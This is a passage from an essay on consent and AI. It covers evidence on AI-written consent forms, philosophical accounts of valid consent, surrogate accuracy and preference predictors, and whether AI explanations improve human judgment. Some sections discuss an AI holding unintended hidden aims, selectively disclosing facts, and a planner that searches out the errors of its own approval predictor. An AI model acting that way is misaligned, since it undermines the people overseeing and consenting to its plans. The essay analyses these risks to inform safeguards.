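How much patients' understanding improves depends heavily on the material they receive. In one American trial, cataract patients who received an information sheet at the reading level of a seven-year-old scored 10.8 out of 12 on a test, against 7.7 for patients who had only the usual conversation. In a Canadian trial, a one-page leaflet about hand surgery made no difference. Patients with and without it later recalled an average of fewer than 1.5 risks.

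*Decision aids* are leaflets, videos or programs that set out the options and their likely results, and help patients work out which results matter most to them. The latest Cochrane review, by Dawn Stacey and colleagues (2024), covers 209 trials. Compared with usual care, the aids raised patients' knowledge by about 12 points on a 100-point scale and nearly doubled the share who had an accurate idea of the risks. Patients who used them were also about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that fitted their own values. This last result is the most relevant to value questions because it concerns the decision itself as well as the facts behind it. It also suggests that people can decide better by their own standards without becoming experts. The aids' effect on what patients remember later is less certain.

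### Consent material written by AI

Language models can rewrite a consent form in seconds and answer a patient's questions at any hour. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of such uses. Twenty-eight assessed documents or answers that a model had written, and only five studied AI as part of the consent process itself.

The few randomised trials are small and measure different things. In a Turkish trial, patients who could ask a model questions before an examination of their heart arteries understood its risks significantly better than patients who had only spoken to a doctor. In a Canadian trial, men who used ChatGPT before a vasectomy consultation needed about 8 minutes with the doctor instead of 11. Their doctors rated their understanding at 8.8 out of 10, against 6.7 for the other men, but these ratings reflect the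 doctors' impressions rather than a test of the patients. In a Chinese trial, patients awaiting a knee replacement who used ChatGPT were less anxious and more satisfied with the explanation, but this is weak evidence of whether they understood it.

Studies of consent documents mostly show that AI makes them easier to read. Koliou and colleagues report that GPT-4 lowered the reading level of forms used at 15 American medical centres from that of a university student to about that of a fourteen-year-old. None of the document studies they reviewed showed that patients then understood more or made better decisions. In a Korean study of forms for liver surgery, a model shortened the sentences, but reviewers rated the new descriptions of risk lower than the old ones. A patient might find such a form clearer because it left out a complication.

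Participants' own reports can't establish how much they understand. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a survey in which more than 80% of people said that they understood a cancer trial better after reading GPT-4's summary of its consent form. The summaries contained errors where the model had gone beyond the original text, and a reader with only the summary would have had no way to notice them. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and today's systems probably make fewer such errors, but new trials are needed to find out whether patients understand more as a result.

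People also care about who does the explaining. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* describes an experiment in which 376 people read the same conversation about an operation. Some learned that the patient had talked to an AI, others that the patient had talked to a junior doctor or the surgeon. Koliou and colleagues report that when an AI had obtained the consent, 88% considered it valid, but only 60% were satisfied with the process. More than 93% were satisfied when a doctor had obtained it. In all three versions, the surgeon had reviewed and approved the paperwork before operating.

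### How far the comparison goes

Patients struggle with material that other people understand well and could teach. A better consent form for a stroke trial more than doubled the share of readers who could identify the drug's main risk. Much of the gap in medicine therefore comes from poor explanations, lack of time and fading memory. A superhuman plan would raise all of these problems, and part of it would remain beyond people's understanding however well it was explained. The medical figures are better read as a warning that people can misunderstand even explainable material than as an estimate of how well they would understand such a plan.

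They also measure what patients know, not whether they can tell acceptable plans from unacceptable ones. A patient who can't define a placebo might make the same choice after a week of lessons. The D.C. Circuit made a similar point when it said that a patient can win damages for a doctor's failure to disclose a risk only if a prudent person who knew of the risk would have refused the treatment. Researchers can't ethically test whether patients would refuse a harmful operation by offering them one. The stroke-drug experiment gives at most a hint that clearer forms change people's choices. Among readers of the original form, 29% said they would be likely to join the trial, compared with 19% for each of the clearer versions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

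The questionnaires also don't test whether patients can imagine living with the results. Canterbury could have learned the 1% figure in a moment and still had little idea what it would be like to spend years on crutches or look for jobs that kept him close to a bathroom. But a patient may know better than the surgeon which losses would hurt most in their own life. Citizens would bring similar knowledge to the century plan if somebody could tell them truthfully which losses to expect.

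In medicine, when a patient misunderstands a treatment, somebody else usually understands it. The patients who thought that a stent would prevent a heart attack could have been corrected by their cardiologists, who mostly knew better. If a surgeon misleads a patient, colleagues can spot the error, and courts can call on other surgeons as expert witnesses. The patient's understanding is therefore one safeguard among several, and the system can tolerate a good deal of confusion.

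Teach-back works because the clinician knows the right answer and can hear when the patient has got it wrong. The comprehension tests also rely on researchers who can mark them. For a superhuman plan, there might be no person who knows all the right answers. Specialists could still mark questions about the parts of the century plan that they understood, such as the cost of the new houses. But the only available examiner for the rest might be the AI that made the plan, or another AI whose marking people could not check either.

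## Can consent be valid without understanding?

Philosophers call consent *valid* when it works as permission. Valid consent makes it acceptable for a surgeon to cut into someone, which would usually be a serious wrong without it. People can validly consent to foolish things, so whether their consent is valid is a narrower question than whether they chose well. It is also narrower than the question the century plan raises, because patients give permission over their own bodies, while a citizen's ruling binds other people too.

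Suppose an AI designs a superhuman ten-year treatment plan for a woman with failing kidneys. The plan would adjust dozens of drugs from day to day, and she agrees to it. Whether the hospital may go ahead depends on what consent is for.

### Consent as authorisation

The most demanding view comes from Faden and Beauchamp (1986), who define informed consent in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* as an *autonomous authorisation*. The patient must act intentionally, with substantial understanding and largely free of other people's control. The patient must also authorise the treatment, not just go along with it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal hasn't authorised it, and they think patients often submit to doctors in the same way. Patients who authorise a treatment lend the doctor their own authority and take on some of the responsibility for what follows.

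Faden and Beauchamp distinguish true authorisation from consent that merely satisfies the rules. Under a North Carolina statute, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the actual patient did not. A patient can also truly authorise an operation without giving legally valid consent. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old who has thought for years about giving her twin a kidney and authorises the operation, but lives in a state where patients must be 21 to consent. They would compare sets of consent rules partly by how often each leads to these two mistakes, accepting consent that isn't true authorisation and rejecting consent that is.

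Cases of serious ignorance support the demanding view. If a man who doesn't want to become sterile agrees to have his prostate removed without being told that this will make him sterile, his consent hardly seems valid.

But the view that valid consent requires understanding may condemn too much, since many trial participants understand so little that researchers would regularly be experimenting on people without valid consent. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, point out that hardly anyone reacts as if this were true. They describe an expert panel that agreed on the facts people must understand before giving samples to a biobank, a store of tissue for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential donors still missed some of these facts after a review and a second test. For several of the facts, more than 30%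 of the experts were unwilling to exclude donors who had missed them. The experts may have realized that their standard was too high, or they may have been reluctant to give up a convenient practice.

### When somebody else has checked

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan rejects the demanding standard for research. In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), a version of an argument he first published in 2003, he says that the standard is an ethical ideal, not a minimum requirement. He also says that it makes researchers wholly responsible for whether participants understand, and that it would end many otherwise ethical trials.

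Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, sets out an argument that consent to some clinical trials can be valid without understanding. Understanding gives people a chance to protect their own interests. But if a trial has passed an ethics committee, is beyond the earliest stage of testing, and offers each participant benefits that outweigh the risks, participants' medical interests are safe even if they misunderstand it. On this argument, their ignorance therefore doesn't invalidate their consent.

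Bromwich replies that almost no trial fits this description. Researchers need extra blood samples, scans or biopsies to collect their data, and these carry risks without helping the participant. In the few studies that need none of these, participants who think the treatment is meant for their own good are right, so there is no misconception to excuse. She also rejects Sreenivasan's suggestion that consent without understanding should count as much as refusal without understanding when the trial is good for the participant. Someone who refuses without understanding may lose a benefit, but nobody wrongs them by leaving them alone.

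Sreenivasan's argument would help the kidney patient only if independent reviewers could reliably judge that the treatment was good for her. No committee of people could fully do that here. Even if one could, it would still be judging her medical interests, and she might care more about spending the next ten years near her grandchildren.

### Consent as a waiver

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) start from the function of consent, which is to set aside particular duties that others owe us, such as the duty not to cut us open. *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), a review of the book, explains that the standard of consent should vary with the duty at stake, so heart surgery needs a higher standard than taking a pulse. Manson and O'Neill also criticise the idea that information passes from doctor to patient as if through a pipe, because patients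 doubt, misread and draw their own conclusions from what they are told.

O'Neill argues in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) that consent matters because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. The patient need not be especially independent-minded, since consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices as much as bold ones.

O'Neill also argues that consent can never be completely specific, because anyone can always describe a procedure in more detail. And people who consent to something don't automatically consent to everything that follows from it. At Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, some parents who had agreed to the removal of tissue later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill thinks their objection was logically correct, even though organs consist of tissue. She proposes giving patients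 a modest amount of accurate information, letting them ask for more, and letting them withdraw whenever that is still possible.

Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a form of communication, and Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), takes them to mean that patients must still understand whatever doctors have a duty to tell them. O'Neill's solution also assumes that patients can use the extra information to check that nobody is deceiving them. The kidney patient could ask the AI for a hundred layers of explanation, but she would soon have to take each new layer on trust.

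### Separating disclosure from understanding

Millum and Bromwich use a pair of cases to argue that disclosure has a different purpose from understanding. A researcher tells a volunteer about two risks of a drug and adds that there may be others. In one version, she knows of only those two risks, while in the other she knows of a third and doesn't mention it. The volunteer understands the same things in both versions, but his consent seems valid only in the first, because in the second the researcher controls his decision by withholding relevant information.

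On this account, people asking for consent must disclose what they know if they have reason to think it relevant and judge that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. The person giving consent needs to understand only that someone is asking for permission, how to give or refuse it, and what it would allow. A patient can validly consent to a blood draw without knowing its risks or purpose, but that consent doesn't allow the nurse to take two pints. The kidney patient would probably meet this standard, since she knows she is agreeing to ten years of drugs chosen by an AI.

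The standard looks too low when the stakes are high. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains an experimental brain implant. They accept that enrolling him may be wrong even if his consent is valid, because researchers also have a duty to help people decide well, and this duty grows with the stakes.

One of Dougherty's cases is harder to explain this way. Mortar fire has trapped a refugee under a damaged shelter. A medic could pull him out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could free him safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses first and kills him. They share no language. The medic mimes moving him, and he gives a thumbs-up. She has hidden nothing she could have told him, and he understands what she is offering to do. Yet his gesture doesn't seem to permit her to risk paralysing him, because he doesn't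 know about that risk or the safer option. Dougherty concludes that she must act in his best interests, although a thumbs-down might still count against moving him.

Dougherty therefore requires that the person asking take reasonable steps to inform the other, and that the other be in a good enough position to choose, which includes knowing the main risks, benefits and alternatives. Smaller gaps in understanding need not invalidate consent. A patient who tries and fails to understand a side effect can still accept the risk if they know roughly how likely and how bad it is. The weakness of this view is that "good enough" is vague, and Dougherty leaves the exact threshold to be worked out for different kinds of consent.

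If the AI can truthfully tell the kidney patient her chance of dying, the likely benefits and how dialysis compares, she might pass this test without understanding the plan. If it can't, the hospital can't excuse itself by saying it did its best to explain. Dougherty's principle applies when those asking for consent know that a person agreed because they were badly placed to choose, as the hospital would here.

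### "Do whatever you think best, doctor"

Some patients don't want the information. Even Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make every decision about treatment. The patient would have to understand the arrangement, including that they are handing over authority and keeping some responsibility. If a patient agreed to it because they thought doctors are there to be obeyed, that would be submission rather than autonomous authorisation.

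Dougherty reaches a similar result by appealing to responsibility. A patient who turns down a doctor's offer to explain the facts can't always complain later about not knowing them. But even very open permission has limits. Dougherty imagines someone who lets a friend surprise them. If the surprise is a punch, they can fairly say they never agreed to it, because they had a rough idea of what the surprise might be and a punch was outside it.

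A patient can say "whatever you think best" to a kidney doctor because she has a rough idea of what kidney doctors do. She is agreeing to a change of tablets, but not to an unannounced experiment. Nobody has a comparable idea of what treatment by a superhuman AI might include, so if she said the same words to one, the limits of her permission would be much less certain. She would have to state limits that she could leave unspoken with a doctor.

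### Samples for research nobody has planned

Biobank donors often give *broad consent*, which covers future studies that nobody has yet designed. By the time researchers can describe these studies, some donors will have moved or died. O'Neill thinks general consent should be enough for later studies of anonymous data, with proper safeguards.

Donors can give broad consent because they risk little. The sample has already left the body, they can withdraw later, and if they refuse, they lose only a chance to be generous. Their permission still has limits, as the Alder Hey parents insisted. Broad consent shows that people can permit actions that nobody can yet describe, but it does little to show that consent to the kidney treatment would be valid, because that treatment would act on the patient's living body for ten years.

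### Experiences nobody can judge in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices whose results people can't imagine beforehand, such as a fanciful offer to become a vampire or the everyday decision to have a first child. Such an experience can teach people something they could learn only by going through it, and can also change what they care about. Would-be parents therefore don't know what parenthood will be like for them or which values they will judge it by afterwards. Paul doesn't think surveys of other parents solve the problem, because relying on them would hand a deeply personal choice to experts. Even a survey in which no vampire regretted the change wouldn't settle whether to become one.

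Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, finds the same problem in treatment with drugs such as psilocybin. In one trial, people who had smoked for decades and had tried to quit about seven times on average took psilocybin to help them stop. Many of those who succeeded said later that quitting was one of the least important effects. In an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, 18% of participants reported a welcome change in their values, while 5% reported a change for the worse.

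Jacobs argues that these patients can give valid permission, especially after a fuller consent process that might include talking to former patients, but that they can't work out whether the treatment suits their values, because it may change those values. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, 2023) likewise calls informed consent "unequal to the task" in such cases. One objection, from a post on BMJ's medical ethics blog, is that consent has never required people to know who they will become. Jacobs agrees that we accept people's consent to marriage without this knowledge, but thinks doctors owe vulnerable patients more help than spouses owe each other.

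The blog's point seems right about permission, but it doesn't address what the person values, which referring a value question is also meant to show. The kidney patient's yes might be valid and still give the AI almost no evidence about whether the treatment is good by her standards. She could even have agreed without considering the question.

### What the person asking owes in return

On views that require less understanding from patients, whoever seeks their consent has more duties. An AI might avoid telling the kidney patient anything false, but Millum and Bromwich also require it to disclose what is relevant. A doctor can often do this in half an hour. An AI might know thousands of relevant facts about her treatment and would have to pick a few, which would give it the kind of control over her decision that disclosure is supposed to prevent. O'Neill's layers would help, because the patient's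 doctors or a separate AI could search the rest for anything important that the first explanation left out.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, requires researchers to tell participants about funding and possible conflicts. The hospital could easily say who built the AI and who profits from the drugs, but it would be less sure about the AI's own aims, because training can produce aims that the developers neither intended nor noticed.

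Limits on what the AI may do look more achievable. The patient could rule out any drug that threatens her sight or alters her personality, and require that she be asked again before any irreversible step. She would understand these limits fully, and her doctors could check some of them with ordinary tests. The limits wouldn't protect her from harms that nobody had thought to rule out. O'Neill adds that consent alone can't justify everything, and that needlessly risky treatment may be wrong even when the patient agrees to it.

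The patient also needs to be able to stop. O'Neill notes that patients can refuse further chemotherapy but can't have an appendix put back. The AI could plan the kidney treatment so that she could stop safely at any stage, though the treatment might then work less well. If her body came to depend on the drugs by the fourth year, so that stopping would kill her, her right to stop would be of little use to her. A treatment that changed her priorities would weaken that right less obviously, because she might no longer want to stop something she would have refused at the start.

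## Can an AI decide as people would if they could understand?

If the kidney patient's consent is poor evidence of what she values, an AI might try to work out what she would have said had she understood the treatment, and act on that instead. Doctors, relatives and judges attempt something similar when a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia. They have rules for this, and researchers have measured how often their conclusions are right.

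### The order of standards

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock set out the usual order of standards for making decisions on behalf of incompetent patients in *Deciding for Others* (1989). Doctors follow any clear instructions the patient gave while competent. Without instructions, a surrogate, usually a close relative, applies *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen if able. If nobody knows the patient well enough to do that, the surrogate uses the *best-interests standard* and chooses what is best for the patient. For an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who is losing blood, substituted judgment would probably rule out a transfusion, while a narrowly medical view of best interests would require one.

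Surrogates have a lot to decide because most people never write instructions. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that even written instructions often don't cover the situation that arises.

In English law, what a patient would have chosen is important evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors, but every other decision for a person who lacks capacity must be in that person's best interests. Section 4 requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced their decision. The decision-maker must also encourage the person to take part as far as possible.

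*Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgment combines a question of fact with a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if able to decide, and the claim is that other people ought to act on the answer. Either could be a problem for an AI, because the question may have no answer, or people may have good reason to reject the answer.

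### The case of Joseph Saikewicz

In April 1976, doctors in Massachusetts diagnosed Joseph Saikewicz, 67, with a form of leukaemia that is always fatal. He had a mental age of about two years and eight months and had lived in state institutions since 1923. He was physically strong. He communicated by gestures and grunts and couldn't tell anyone whether he was in pain. His two sisters preferred not to get involved.

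Without treatment, he would die within weeks or months, probably painlessly. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40% chance of a remission that would probably last between 2 and 13 months. It would make him much sicker at first. The drugs would have to run into a vein for 12 or 24 hours a day for up to five days, and because he wouldn't understand why he was being treated, staff would probably have to restrain him.

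Most people with this disease choose chemotherapy, but the guardian a probate judge appointed for the case recommended against it, as did the two doctors treating Saikewicz. The judge ordered it withheld, and the state's highest court upheld the order in July. Saikewicz died of pneumonia in September, without pain, and the court published its reasons the following year.

Liacos (1977) wrote for the court in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* that the decision should be the one Saikewicz would have made if he were competent, but taking into account his "present and future incompetency". The imagined Saikewicz therefore understands chemotherapy and also knows that the real Saikewicz would undergo it without understanding it. Other patients put up with the sickness it causes because they know what the treatment is for, whereas Saikewicz would have experienced only the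 pain and the strange surroundings.

For this reason, Liacos thought that the choices of other leukaemia patients had no direct bearing on what Saikewicz would have chosen. A fair comparison would be with people deciding whether to accept something outside all their previous experience, knowing only that it would hurt, that others might tie them down, and that they could not comprehend its benefits. People deciding whether to accept a superhuman AI's plan would be in much the same position, although the plan might not hurt them.

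Liacos compared the case with that of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state whose father had asked a New Jersey court for permission to have her respirator turned off. Her father could draw on their many years of close relationship. Nobody had comparable evidence about Saikewicz. The considerations that the judge counted against treatment, such as his age, the side effects and the small chance of remission, would appear in any assessment of his best interests. The only one specific to him was that he could not understand or cooperate, so it is hard to see which of his own values the court had discovered.

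New York's highest court rejected this kind of reasoning in 1981. John Storar, a man with a similar disability, had bladder cancer, and his mother wanted to stop his blood transfusions. The court said that asking what he would want if competent was like asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?", and held that the transfusions should have continued.

Under the test Massachusetts kept, a judge cannot authorise treatments such as antipsychotic drugs merely because they would be good for the patient, according to the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014). The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 5-306A* requires a specific finding that the person would consent if able. Doctors were unhappy with the role the case gave judges. Arnold Relman, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued that families and physicians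 should make these decisions, and that sending them to court would prolong many patients' suffering.

### How often surrogates are right

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a surrogate chose correctly, so they ask people who are still competent. A patient says what they would want in an imagined situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer. David Shalowitz and two colleagues pooled 16 such studies in 2006, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who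 hadn't. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

The finding about discussion is surprising, and not every study supports it. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. But *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, reports that such conversations seem to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know, without making their answers more accurate.

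Even 68% may overstate surrogates' accuracy, because many of these questions have a popular answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* put four stroke scenarios to 200 pairs of patients and surrogates and found 76.5% agreement overall. In one scenario, 195 of the 200 patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly, but always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. In another, 19 patients wanted a procedure to remove the clot, and their surrogates identified only two of them. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. Surrogates who miss nearly everyone with an unusual wish have the same weakness as the lenient reviewer who approves nearly every plan, good or bad.

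Some surrogates try to do what is best for the patient rather than predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Patients also change their minds, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a review that found about 30% do so unpredictably. Even a perfect prediction of what a patient wants today may therefore be wrong when the decision is made.

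### Preference predictors

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried replacing surrogates with a crude rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they would have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. In scenarios that were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%.

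*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces how Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. This statistical model would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people similar in age, religion, education and so on. The first machine-learning version appeared in 2025. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that its makers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They built three models, based on demographic facts, the kind of data found in medical records, and richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted participants' wishes more accurately than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

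Critics of the statistical approach object that a patient is entitled to a decision based on their own values, even if the averages give the right answer. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model trained further on material by or about the individual patient. No full prototype existed when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They are encouraged by a study in which a model built on interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later.

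The closest thing to a direct test is a small study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 people in Singapore trained an AI agent to decide about resuscitation for them in five scenarios. The agent was built on GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. The participants agreed with 86.7% of its decisions, which would be 65 out of 75, but they had just told it their preferences on this subject. An agent that had to work from old emails might do much worse. It might also express the most common view in its original training data using the patient's favourite expressions, which the family would find very convincing.

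*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that a personalised predictor is unnecessary if there is good evidence of what the patient wanted and unhelpful if there isn't. This seems too simple, since families often have scattered evidence that they can't put together. Still, a predictor could be most confident when it has the least evidence. Ars Technica reported in October 2025 that no hospital had yet deployed an AI surrogate, though one researcher was preparing a pilot in the United States.

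*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Of these, 21 supported using a predictor, but they wanted to decide how to use its prediction. The other five wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

### Margo's earlier self

Even if a predictor were perfect, someone would still have to specify which version of the patient it should predict. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who struck a visiting medical student as remarkably happy. She enjoyed mystery novels, though her place in the book changed at random from day to day, and she loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Dworkin imagined that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed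 dementia. If she now catches pneumonia, should doctors give her antibiotics?

Dworkin thought they should respect the document. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as the pleasure of a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern what a person thinks makes their life as a whole good. Only the earlier Margo could judge her critical interests, and he thought her judgment still held.

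Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that many people don't see their lives as stories that need a fitting end. Margo also signed away her antibiotics without knowing what dementia would be like for her, and nobody had to inform her first, though doctors must inform a patient who consents to an operation. Competent people are free to change their minds when life turns out better than they feared, but Dworkin's rule would deny Margo that freedom. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska later took a position between Dworkin's and Dresser's, arguing that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things long after they lose the ability to plan for them.

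Massachusetts has a partial answer. In *Matter of Guardianship of Roe* (1981), its highest court gave great weight to a preference that someone expressed while presumed competent, unless the person actually lacked capacity at the time or would, on reflection, not stick to it in the changed circumstances. But a judge who uses the second exception is still imagining what a competent Margo would decide, whereas Dresser wanted doctors to look at Margo as she is now.

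The century plan would create the same conflict between people living now, who may hate the idea of the new cities, and people born there, who may like them. Dresser's side looks stronger here than it does for Margo, because the later citizens will be separate people who can think clearly and never agreed to the plan. This is so even though the plan will have shaped their tastes.

### Support instead of substitution

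Many disability-rights advocates think it is a mistake to look for a substitute decision. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. In *supported decision-making*, a person still makes the decision but picks someone they trust to explain the options in plain words, come along to the clinic or the bank, and help others understand what the person wants. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention said supported decision-making should replace substitute decision-making altogether. It also said that if nobody can establish what a person wants even after serious efforts, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of the best-interests standard.

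A supporter who had known Saikewicz for years might have learned to read his gestures. Although Saikewicz had lived at the Belchertown school since 1928, the court had no evidence based on such knowledge. For someone in a coma, however, the "best interpretation" looks much like substituted judgment. A supporter can also begin to steer the person's decisions, especially when the person depends on the supporter for everything else.

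For superhuman plans, the approach suggests that an AI should help people reach their own decision before it tries to predict what they would decide. This seems right to the extent that such help works, although the most capable helper available might be the system that wrote the plan.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed what amounts to substituted judgment for all of humanity. He suggested that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up closer together. The AI would act only where these improved wishes agreed. It would predict what wiser people would decide about a value question and carry that out, rather than asking people to decide, though Yudkowsky did consider giving a human a final veto.

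In a simple case of extrapolation, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, and a friend who knows the diamond is in box B hands him box B instead. Yudkowsky saw that most cases would be harder, and he named several ways extrapolation could go wrong. *Distance* is how far the improved wish lies from anything the present person would recognise, *spread* is how unpredictable the result is, and *muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict one another. He also wanted the AI to require more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow future than to keep it out of one. Yudkowsky soon considered the details outdated, but the proposal remains the best-known attempt to have an AI follow human values that people cannot yet state.

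### Whether the question has an answer

There is clearly a fact about which box the man would choose if he knew where the diamond was, because he lacks only one piece of information and learning it would leave him the same man. But to understand the century plan, a citizen would have to learn for decades, perhaps with a mind unlike any human one. Her conclusion could depend on whether she learned first about the famine forecasts or about the families who had to leave the market towns. If half of her possible better-informed selves approved the plan and half rejected it, the result would depend on which self the AI chose, and calling it her view would be misleading.

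Philosophers have debated this question in relation to individual well-being. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want for their actual self. David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single mind could hold all the relevant experience. For instance, part of the experience of living an Amish life may be not knowing what other lives are available, and someone who has tried them all can't know what that is like. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the fully informed version of a person might be so different from the actual person that the actual person would have no reason to accept their advice.

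Liacos's test is closer to Railton's proposal than to Yudkowsky's. The imagined Saikewicz asks what to do for a man who will never understand the needle in his arm, rather than what he would enjoy with a better mind. An AI could likewise ask what fully informed citizens would want for citizens who will stay uninformed. It would then have to consider how bewildering it is to live through changes that nobody can explain. This makes the question more humane but leaves open which informed citizens to consult.

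Experiments could test how far extrapolation works. An AI might predict what several hundred people will think about enclosed farming after studying it for a month, and researchers could then teach those people and compare their views with the prediction. They could also teach the material in different orders to see whether opinions converge. Accurate predictions and converging opinions would justify some trust in extrapolation on questions that people can learn about. There may be no right answer to questions beyond human understanding, and Conitzer suspects this is true when his council guesses what ants would want.

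Earp and colleagues face a milder version of this difficulty in hospitals. No one can confirm a prediction with a patient who dies or never recovers, and a patient who does recover may have been changed by the illness. They conclude that all methods share this problem and that doctors should use whichever does best in tests on competent people. That is reasonable for resuscitation, because competent people have opinions about it. But no such group exists for the parts of a superhuman plan that no human has ever understood.

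### When the surrogate also writes the plan

Most patients who need a surrogate once had views about hospitals, pain and dependence on others. People have never had views about the parts of the century plan that nobody can follow, so in this respect they are more like Saikewicz than Quinlan. But unlike Quinlan, they are conscious and can say a great deal about farms and towns. They also disagree with one another, so an AI that correctly predicted every citizen's informed opinion would still have to decide what to do about the minority.

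The surrogate's position is different too. In the Saikewicz case, doctors described the treatment, a guardian investigated and made a recommendation, and a judge decided. For later cases, Liacos wanted the guardian to present every reasonable argument for prolonging the patient's life. If the judge was still not persuaded that the patient would refuse the treatment, the patient would get it.

If the same AI writes a plan and predicts whether people would approve it, its prediction errors may no longer be random. Suppose its predictor wrongly passes 30% of the plans that informed people would reject. If the planner tries ten such plans and the predictor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A planner that searches for predicted approval will tend to find the predictor's mistakes, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers could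 reduce this danger by building the predictor separately and limiting how often the planner can query it.

The AI could also tell people what it predicts, which no surrogate can do with a patient in a coma. If it predicted that citizens would stop minding the loss of the market towns once they understood the plan, they could reply that they would rather not become people who didn't mind.

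## Do explanations help people judge AI advice, or only make them follow it?

An AI could recommend the century plan, give its reasons and leave the decision to people, instead of predicting how they would judge it. This would help only if the reasons made a bad recommendation easier to spot. Researchers have run many experiments comparing how people decide when an AI's advice comes with an explanation and when it doesn't. In most of them, the explanations have done little to help people tell good advice from bad.

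### Agreement and accuracy

*Overreliance* means following AI advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* usually means doing neither. Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A person sees each answer and decides whether to accept it, first without explanations and then with them.

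| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 54 | 61 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 12 | 19 |
| Agreement with the AI | 66% | 80% |
| Final answers correct | 72% | 72% |

In this made-up case, the explanations lead the person to accept the AI's answer seven more times when it is right and seven more times when it is wrong, so agreement rises by 14 points but accuracy stays the same. The result would be worse for someone approving a country's plans, because the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 18% to 24%, and the country has to live with the plans it approves.

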